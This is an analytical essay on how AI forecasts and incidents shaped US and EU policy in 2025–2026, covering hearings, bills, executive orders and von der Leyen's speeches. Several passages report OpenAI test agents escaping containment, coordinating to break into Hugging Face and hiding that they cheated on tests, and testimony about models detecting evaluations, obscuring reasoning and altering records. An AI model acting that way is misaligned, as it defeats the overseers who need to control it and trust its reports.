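The senators gave no date for superintelligence. Their programme resembles the one Beall requested in June, but he made that request to a House committee, and others wanted the same thing.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal supported AI regulation before the forecasts of 2025. In September 2023 they proposed that an independent body license the makers of advanced AI, so in that respect their 2025 bill was milder. Their view of the danger had changed more. The 2023 proposal dealt mainly with harms from models like GPT-4 and from high-risk uses, whereas the 2025 bill included legal definitions of superintelligence and loss of control.

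Their subcommittee had by then heard years of testimony on the subject. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told it that AGI might be only three years away. The senators' record is better evidence of conceptual use than anything in the House hearing, because it shows what they had heard, their earlier position and a later text that differs in the relevant way. Congress had not voted on the bill by the end of 2025.

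A smaller measure passed as part of the annual defence act, which Trump signed in December 2025. It required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI and to study the likely path of models that could lead to AGI. This came nineteen months after the four senators had asked for an estimate of AGI's likelihood.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

Predictions about work spread faster. On 28 May 2025 Amodei told Axios, without offering a calculation, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment was then a little over 4%, or about 7 million people, and his range would mean roughly 17 to 34 million.

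The forecast came up at the China hearing four weeks later. Tokuda asked Clark about Amodei's suggestion of a tax on AI companies' revenues, and mentioned the possible "loss of 10 to 20 percent of white-collar jobs". She had combined the percentage from one part of the forecast with the workers from the other. She also credited the point to Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat who had asked about displaced workers but had not given that figure. Clark did not correct her, although the forecast came from his own chief executive.

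Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, pressed Clark for remedies. Clark recommended that AI companies share more data on how people use their systems at work. "Data is fine, but anything else?" Khanna asked, and Clark said the data would show what to do next. The proposal was modest given that Clark's company expected Depression-era unemployment, possibly within a year. Beall was blunter, and feared that people would become "not just unemployed" but "unemployable".

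On 6 October 2025 Bernie Sanders published a report by his staff from the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. It estimated that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, about three in every five. The staff got this number by having ChatGPT estimate how much of each occupation the technology could replace, based on job descriptions in a federal database. ChatGPT's estimates were 89% for fast-food and counter workers, 64% for accountants and 47% for truck drivers. There are about 3.8 million fast-food and counter workers, so they alone account for about 3.4 million of the jobs.

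The arithmetic is sound, but the total depends on percentages that have no independent check. Some errors would normally cancel out when estimates for hundreds of occupations are added up. But ChatGPT made all of these estimates, so if it tends to overrate automation, it would do so for every occupation and the errors would add up. ChatGPT was also trained on text that includes many predictions about AI and jobs, some of them by AI companies, so its estimates partly repeated existing forecasts.

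Older methods have not done well either. In 2013 two Oxford researchers judged 47% of American jobs to be at high risk of computerisation within perhaps a decade or two, but twelve years later the number of Americans with jobs had risen. Errors in forecasts about earlier technology, such as cash registers, do not rule out accurate forecasts about language models. Sanders's staff also presented their figure as only one possible future.

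Sanders's remedies included a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and seats for workers on company boards. He had introduced a bill for the 32-hour week in March 2024, 19 months before the report. As with Hinton's odds, he used a frightening number to support a programme he already had.

A month after Sanders's report, on 5 November, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI. Hawley justified it by saying that "experts project" unemployment of 10–20% within five years. That was the range one chief executive, Amodei, had guessed in an interview just over five months earlier.

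In its May 2024 roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group had already welcomed a bill to have government statisticians track jobs lost and created by automation, so it would be unfair to call Hawley and Warner's bill a product of Amodei's guess. Their bill's quarterly layoff counts would help show whether he was right. However, companies would report their own reasons for layoffs, and a firm that wants to look modern may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

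## Was it forecasts or incidents that moved Washington in 2026?

On 25 March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a research institute that advises the American government, asked a Senate cybersecurity subcommittee to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) said such a model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cyberspace. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his warning that AGI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as an unmatched ability to find and exploit holes in an enemy's defences.

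About a year later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said was so good at breaking into computer systems that only selected customers could use it. Mythos was not AGI, but it was similar enough to Mitre's example to compare how the government responded to each. The closest thing to a result of his testimony was the study of AGI that Congress ordered from the Pentagon in December 2025, which other people had also wanted. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the White House began to reverse its policy.

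The rest of 2026 went much the same way, with officials acting soon after something had happened.

| When | What had just happened | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Anthropic announced Mythos | House members asked about human destruction, and the White House discussed reviewing models before release |
| 2 June | House members and Trump allies had asked for action | Trump signed an order creating voluntary reviews |
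| 23 July | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 9–11 September | Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic | Dozens of members called for action |
| 14 September | Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown | Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax |
| 29 September | Company chiefs had spent two weeks discussing a slower pace | Trump and six companies announced a voluntary accord |
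| November | Democrats had won both houses of Congress | House members formed an AI safety caucus |

The middle column contains no published scenario or survey, although the AI Futures Project released a new scenario in July. This supports the view that incidents and company insiders, rather than forecasts, moved Washington.

But a table of dates will favour incidents. A break-in happens on a particular day and gets a response that week, whereas a forecast may take a year or more to influence officials' thinking, as Carol Weiss found with most research. If earlier forecasts taught officials how to interpret the events of 2026, the evidence would be more in what they said and proposed than in the timing.

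### Mythos and the return of government reviews

On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), many of the members' concerns were specific. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's use in the war with Iran, AI's energy consumption and the climate.

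Many also worried about Mythos. Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

Mythos doesn't fully explain that question. A model that can break into banks raises worries about bank security, but Crane's concern about destruction also depended on the idea that AI will keep improving until people can't control it. Both forecasters and Hollywood had been spreading that idea for years. Mark Beall, a panelist who had warned the House China committee about loss of control in 2025, could also have supplied it, though his reported remarks this time were about America's competitive edge. Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank ITIF, answered that he didn't think AI was "going to kill us", but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

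The White House had further to move than Congress, because its officials had spent a year calling fears about AI exaggerated. By early May they were discussing a working group of executives and officials, and perhaps a formal review of new models before release. They also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing centre early access to their models. The administration had removed the word "safety" from the centre's name in June 2025.

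Platformer credits Mythos with the reversal, and the officials' concerns support that explanation. They were worried about hacking, which Mythos could already do, and about who would get hold of the model. Neither concern depended on a belief in superintelligence. Vance called the AI companies that April after a briefing on the model.

The letter that House members sent on 13 May was just as closely tied to events, since every concern in it was about a model that already existed. MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026) counts 35 signatories, led by Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, while Axios' *AI+ Government* counts 32. They asked Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, for a voluntary framework that would let more defenders use such models. According to the text on Latta's website, they also asked for consistent criteria on when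 to expand, limit or delay access, and cited reports that unauthorised users had already reached Mythos through an outside vendor.

The administration was already considering an order, but internal disagreements had delayed it, according to Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026). Five days after the letter, more than 60 people affiliated with Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked him to make reviews mandatory. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that they feared control by "unelected elites".

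Trump's order of 2 June asked companies to submit new models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, and replaced compute thresholds with a classified hacking benchmark. The order was voluntary, but the same month the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use, and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls at the end of June. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, called the month's events an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of advanced AI.

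In August, five Democratic senators who wanted oversight of AI complained that the Trump administration's decisions were unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework agencies were using to review models, which was still not public.

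### AI 2040, a plan nobody in office had asked for

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July as a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. The new scenario, by six authors including Kokotajlo and Larsen, describes year by year how governments follow their advice and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without intervention, the scenario has it arriving in 2030, which is Larsen's median date. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he expected it sooner.

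Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny". A planner writes out what would happen if someone carried out the plan, in enough detail to notice where it fails. In this scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates choose between racing ahead of China and making a deal with it. Under the deal, companies in several countries develop AI slowly and disclose nearly everything except their model weights, so that outsiders can check for cheating.

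Within weeks Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might have been wrong to write his plan as a story in which nothing important happens until the United States and China agree. People who are wary of China say that America can't regulate AI until China does, but he now thought China would be more likely to agree to a deal if America had already started to regulate its own companies.

He did not expect Washington to welcome the plan. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, he said it was worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". No official appears to have endorsed the plan that summer or mentioned reading it, whereas Vance had mentioned reading *AI 2027*.

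Soon after *AI 2040* appeared, about 1,000 AI company employees signed a letter saying that governments should be able to slow the pace of AI development and should coordinate with one another on it. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly accepted the idea. The letter encouraged Kokotajlo and led him to change his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt Plan A.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also responded to the employees' letter. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues listed proposals they considered worth adopting even if AI never automates its own research. They relied on a trend forecast in which AI's abilities double every seven months in software and every five months in hacking. They thought there was good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but that nobody knew how much faster AI would then improve or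 how dangerous that would be. An official who adopted one of the proposals would be acting partly on a forecast, though not on a dated narrative scenario.

### Two bills on one day

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated through a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told senators that the agents had been cheating on the tests and spent days trying to hide it.

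Loss of control had not been high on the House Democrats' agenda just before this, although *AI 2027* had been public for 15 months. The party's commission on AI held a listening session for members on 14 July, where the three big subjects were jobs, energy and child safety, a senior aide told Guggenheim (2026, *AI's Economic Reckoning*). Many senior Democrats saw no advantage in proposing rules for the most advanced models before an election they expected to win.

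Nine days later, House members introduced two bills on those models. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems and, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), would authorise the government to restrict or shut down dangerous models. Its sponsors presented it as a response to the break-in.

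Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces the other bill, the FRONTIER Act, to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released seven weeks earlier. The draft already required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside auditors. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but noted that in exchange it would ban state laws about how companies develop models for three years.

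The sponsors wrote the audit provisions before the Hugging Face break-in, so the idea could not have come from it. At most, the break-in gave them a good week to introduce the bill on its own.

The July incident did change what others wanted to add. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for new language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). On 9 September, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a Stop Rogue AI Act that would have a federal standards agency write guidance on finding, tracking and controlling AI agents. Both proposals address what went wrong in July, which is good evidence that the incident shaped the content of proposed legislation.

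### A resignation, then a rush of proposals

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after four months there. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and several of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for action within three days.

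Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ro Khanna wanted a new federal regulator, and Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wanted a bipartisan Senate committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for urgent talks with China, and the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. Bernie Sanders invited members to a private briefing on AI risks. Such briefings can have considerable influence but leave little evidence of it.

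A policy adviser says in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, that this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That may be true of most of the House, but senators had heard from Yoshua Bengio in 2023 and from William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, in 2024. Kokotajlo had also resigned from OpenAI and explained why. None of those warnings had caused a reaction like that week's.

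Coxon's statement was a forecast, because it described a future disaster and gave a date for it. Unlike Saunders's, it came after a summer in which members had learned that hundreds of AI agents could cooperate in an attack and try to conceal their behaviour. Coxon also gave up his shares to make it, eight weeks before an election. So the incidents may have led officials to take a forecast seriously, rather than forecasts helping them understand the incidents.

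Josh Hawley's letter to Sam Altman that week drew on both an incident and a forecast. Hawley was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, he also cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said his inquiry would cover the industry's wider dangers.

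Other lawmakers' positions changed less than they seemed to. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their ban on superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. They cited Hugging Face, but Sanders had been seeking a pause on data centres for much longer. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a bill against nuclear and biological threats involving AI, and Ted Cruz, who had just quoted Musk's odds on television, hoped it would gain support. The bill revived one that Klobuchar had introduced in 2023 with John Thune, now the Senate's Republican leader. The case for it grew the same week, when Anthropic said it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, as The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports.

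Some officials discounted the warnings. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Cruz and David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision was his own.

### The president and the Speaker

When asked on 10 September whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction, Trump said, "No, I don't have any." He was concerned instead that America might fail to win the race. Two days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed.

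WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that on 14 September Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave two reasons for not hurrying. On television on 13 September, he said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that he also said Congress was less qualified to write the rules than the people building the technology. That weekend, however, those people were asking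 for a slowdown.

A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to keep the chamber in session until it passed AI safeguards, but he sent members home a day early. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone. By 28 September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) identified only one measure that Congress might plausibly pass, a weak one on electricity costs.

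The president's opinion affected officials who disagreed with him. A former cybersecurity official told Sanger and Volz (*As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*) that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president" and that technology executives called Trump to stop policies they disliked. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, told them that when progress is exponential, a government can only respond too early or too late, and that the world had missed its chance to be too early.

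On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced the voluntary accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The companies accepted responsibility for developing AI safely and promised to have "layers of controls and audits". Trump called this "morally binding". Richard Blumenthal replied that a company could stop being morally bound.

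The voluntary accord is hard to call a change of position, because Trump could sign it without accepting that AI might escape control. It went further than his policy of early 2025, when he ended the existing safety tests, but most of that change in policy had come by June, after Mythos. In September he was responding to company chiefs who wanted something done, five weeks before an election in which AI was unpopular.

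### Kokotajlo before the Senate

The day after the accord, Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents in the subcommittee he chairs, which covers disasters, the District of Columbia and the census. Kokotajlo was one of five witnesses. He was there partly because of an incident, which he referred to throughout his statement. He published the statement as Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*.

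His forecast took up only a few sentences. He said AI companies were trying to automate all of AI research and could succeed "any year now", and he guessed there was about a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028. The group that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand agents, and he said a company with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. People who now manage AI systems like employees would be more like a company's board, relying on the AI's own explanations of what it was doing.

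Kokotajlo also argued that bad behaviour was becoming harder to detect. Models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test says less about what they will do elsewhere. Their written reasoning has become harder for researchers to follow. Models are also becoming good enough at hacking to alter the records that would expose them.

The first of his two recommendations was that the companies be much more open. OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate only one of several incidents, and for only six days on its premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

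His second proposal was that government make companies move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of their computing power for research and development. Cutting that share to 10%, a figure he gave as an example, would free about 40% of their computing power for customers and safety work.

The effect would wear off if the limit stayed at 10%, because the companies keep buying chips. If a company's total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the performance of leading AI supercomputers, it would rise from 100 units to 500 in about 21 months. A tenth of that is 50, the amount the company used for research before the limit. Until then, research would still have far less computing power than it would without the limit, and 21 months is a long time on Kokotajlo's forecast.

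Senators showed interest in openness, mainly by supporting other people's proposals. Painter had also asked for more public information about incidents, and Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several members supported him. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked witnesses about laws on incident reporting. No senator appears to have taken up the proposal on computing power.

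Kokotajlo's description of AI systems building their own successors led to an argument about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because America could lose its lead if it slowed down and China did not. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, was more certain that China would not pause. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Liu (2026) records the exchange in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

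Gallego asked another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research, how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people couldn't interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. Researchers had seen this behavior in an OpenAI model the year before.

Hawley was instead preparing a bill to make companies liable for recklessly designed agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He wanted to discuss holding companies responsible "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

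Liability is a sensible response to a break-in, because the victim can sue. It does much less about the danger Kokotajlo described, because people can't sue over misbehaviour they don't notice, and there may be no courts if an AI system takes over.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined the two, the result doesn't separate fear of losing control of AI from worry about electricity bills. Voters also passed dozens of local measures restricting data centres, mostly because of utility costs, noise and strain on infrastructure.

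Ansari was one of the first members to respond to the result with a demand. The day after the election, she called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. At the April roundtable, her reported concerns had been Iran, energy and the climate. She may already have had broader concerns about AI, but if she changed her mind after April, she did so in the same months as the break-in and Coxon's resignation.

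Sanders and Casar had by then introduced their ban. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) describes a pause on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is working, and prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. The European Union uses the same threshold.

By the beginning of December, Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of advanced models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members from both parties. Moran leads it with two Democrats, Don Beyer and George Whitesides. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to find out why and advise Congress on what to do. Incoming committee leaders opposed a plan for a select committee on AI because they wanted to protect their own jurisdiction.

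The measures that did advance owed little to fears of losing control of AI, whether those fears came from a scenario or from a break-in. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to proceed with a bill on permits for energy projects, which includes protections for electricity customers. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip export limits to the defence bill after a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China.

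A safety law in 2027 would also have to get past Trump, as the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* points out. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. If all Democrats agreed, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

### Were some officials prepared?

There is some evidence that earlier forecasts taught officials how to interpret the events of 2026. Members of Congress who had talked about loss of control before April reacted somewhat sooner than the rest, and with proposals somewhat better suited to the danger. In June 2025 Moran had asked witnesses about AI doing its own research, and that September Lieu had attended a conference on AGI. They introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Coxon's resignation prompted dozens of their colleagues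 to speak up. Bill Foster, who had been at the same conference, joined Lieu in pressing for a select committee.

But these members may already have been interested in AI. Lieu, for example, had been introducing AI bills since 2023. Members with that interest are more likely both to hear forecasts and to respond quickly to a break-in, so their speed doesn't show that the forecasts made them act faster.

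Hawley's response is evidence against the idea. He and Blumenthal had put definitions of superintelligence and loss of control into a bill in September 2025, so he was at least as likely as any other Republican senator to have those concepts ready. But when an AI company then lost control of its agents, he turned to product liability, a legal doctrine far older than computers. Blumenthal, however, urged support for their earlier bill at the hearing.

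The language used in Washington in autumn 2026 could point to either forecasts or incidents. On 15 September ten House members, including Beyer, Lieu, Obernolte and Trahan, asked their leaders to act on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports the letter, and MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* says its evidence came from the independent review of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research. That evidence was about the past, but people who call an event a warning shot expect something worse to follow, and a single break-in can't establish that. Hobbhahn used the same phrase before the Senate two weeks later. AI safety researchers have used it for years, but it is also ordinary English, so the lawmakers may not have taken it from them.

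The best sign that a forecast influenced Washington is Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act after the election. Politico reported that she was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes. The Hugging Face agents cheated, cooperated and hid what they were doing, but they did not build their own successors, so Trahan was relying on someone's prediction of where AI is heading. The prediction may not have been Kokotajlo's, since Anthropic had warned about recursive self-improvement in June and Hobbhahn discussed it at the same hearing.

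Dated drafts of Trahan's bill would help show where the new clause came from. If it was in a staff draft before Coxon resigned, his resignation can't explain it. If it first appeared in October, the hearing becomes a likelier source. It would also help to have the names of staff who took part in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, and members' statements about the break-in from before METR and Redwood published their review on 26 August. A member who in July already described the break-in as an early case of AI escaping control, rather than as a hack or a security failure, had probably learned to see it that way beforehand.

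## How were AI forecasts received in Britain, the European Union, China and international bodies?

Ursula von der Leyen is president of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws and budgets. In a prepared budget speech on 20 May 2025, she said the officials who negotiated the current EU budget had not expected AI to approach human reasoning until about 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. In his New York Times interview, published the next day, Vance mentioned a forecast in passing and gave no date.

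### The forecast in the budget speech

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen complained that officials had committed 90% of the EU's current seven-year budget from the start. Less than 4% was flexible, leaving under €50 billion of about €1.2 trillion for surprises. AI was her first example of a surprise, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves.

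She was therefore using a forecast to argue that forecasts are unreliable. If expectations could move by 24 years during one budget cycle, nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next. Her argument would hold even if AI took until 2040 to reason like a person. But expectations can also move because officials start listening to different people, which doesn't make the future any harder to predict.

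Something like that may have happened here. The latest AI Impacts survey published by then gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, so the forecast she treated as out of date was close to what researchers were still giving.

The European Commission president's phrase "approach human reasoning" is looser than "do every task", so she may have meant an easier goal, and she gave no test for it. Two months after her remark, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A supporter could say that they had approached human reasoning a year early, though a sceptic could point to the AI agents that were still bungling office tasks that summer. *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, a post on LessWrong, suggested reading the remark as a general shift towards shorter timelines rather than an attempt at a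 prediction.

### Whom the Commission had listened to

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim and got an answer about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission said it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature, and it named Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI.

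The ICCL then published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. By 10 November, 73 scientists had signed it (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025), and within a week there were more than 200 signatories. The letter called the chief executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). The signatories also thought the Commission was weakening its ability to judge the claims of companies it regulates (Combs, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, 2025).

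They named the three executives in that passage but not Bengio, a professor with no AI company to promote. His inclusion weakens the charge that the Commission had only repeated sales talk, but it gives little support to the date. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Bengio had allowed for anything from a few years to two decades. Huang had said in 2024 that AI might pass any human test within five years, and Altman had written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Only Amodei's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027 comes close to "next year", and 2026 was the early end of his range. Judging by the four men's best-known public statements, the Commission had taken the earliest of their forecasts and presented it as what "we" expect.

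It is also unclear whether the speechwriters used these sources in May or officials looked for them after the ICCL asked. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reported that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT. The ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. A spokesperson said that Commission staff used AI in their daily work with human oversight. The ChatGPT link doesn't settle when the source was found, because someone may have used the chatbot while drafting the speech or months later while drafting the reply.

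The Commission backed away from the claim without withdrawing it. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson says the Commission is not predicting human-level AI next year, only that progress is faster than older forecasts suggested, and that planning must stay flexible, which was also the speech's conclusion.

### Did any money or rule follow?

On 16 July 2025, eight weeks after the speech, the Commission proposed a budget of about €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. Von der Leyen called it "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. The speech and the proposal alone might suggest that the forecast influenced the budget.

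The forecast that AI would reach human reasoning in 2026 was used symbolically, to illustrate a budget reform that was already under way. Von der Leyen promised a competitiveness fund in July 2024, when she was seeking a second term, and in February 2025 the European Commission criticised the current budget as too rigid. In the summary of its proposal, the Commission cites global uncertainty and the need to repay pandemic-era debt as reasons for the new design.

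The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), dated 9 April, six weeks before the speech, offers a better case for influence. It includes plans for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*, based on a copy seen before publication, described the gigafactories as able to support models edging towards AGI. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) quote the plan's expectation that the next generation of models will bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and argue that the Commission had built speculation into its policy.

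Here an official document does cite a forecast as a reason for spending. But von der Leyen had announced €20 billion for gigafactories at the Paris summit in February, two months earlier. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had also called for more computing power for AI in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness. Europe would have wanted the chips anyway, for ordinary industrial reasons. The expectation of AGI may have affected the size of the sites, since 100,000 chips in one place is far more than most businesses need but suits a company training a very large model.

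Shrishak and Birhane's other examples are less convincing. One is a text tool for Commission staff that costs about €7 million over three years, which the Commission could buy without believing in AGI. Another is a statement by Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, that machines now surpass people in intelligence, "what previously made us unique". He gave no evidence and endorsed Huang in the same speech, but he was describing the present rather than making a forecast, and the speech was about making Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

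The Commission did little in its rulemaking to suggest that it expected human-level reasoning in 2026. The AI Act, including its threshold for the largest models, predates the speech. On 19 November 2025, nine days after the scientists' letter, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, beyond their planned start in August 2026. Technical standards were late and companies had complained. The delay shows that the forecast hadn't made officials hurry, but it doesn't prove that they thought the most capable systems were far away, because the Commission left the separate duties on makers of general-purpose models in place.

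### Von der Leyen and the call to slow down

Von der Leyen cited company chiefs again on 16 September 2026, this time to argue for caution. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she warned the European Parliament about models that help to build more capable versions of themselves. She said the chief executives of the most advanced companies had themselves called for slowing down on such models and for the industry to "pace the frontier".

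Amodei had published his essay calling for a slower pace four days earlier. She also cited agents that had escaped their test environments, including in the Hugging Face incident, as signs of worse to come. Her argument depended on a belief about the future, but she supported it with recent events and insiders' statements, the same kinds of evidence that moved Congress that month.

She had raised this worry in her annual speech of September 2023, when she quoted the statement in which hundreds of experts and executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She also proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. Her remedy changed in 2026. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) commits it to bringing the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support their own efforts, and to continuing to work with partners on evaluation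 and early warning. It contains no new limit on AI companies.

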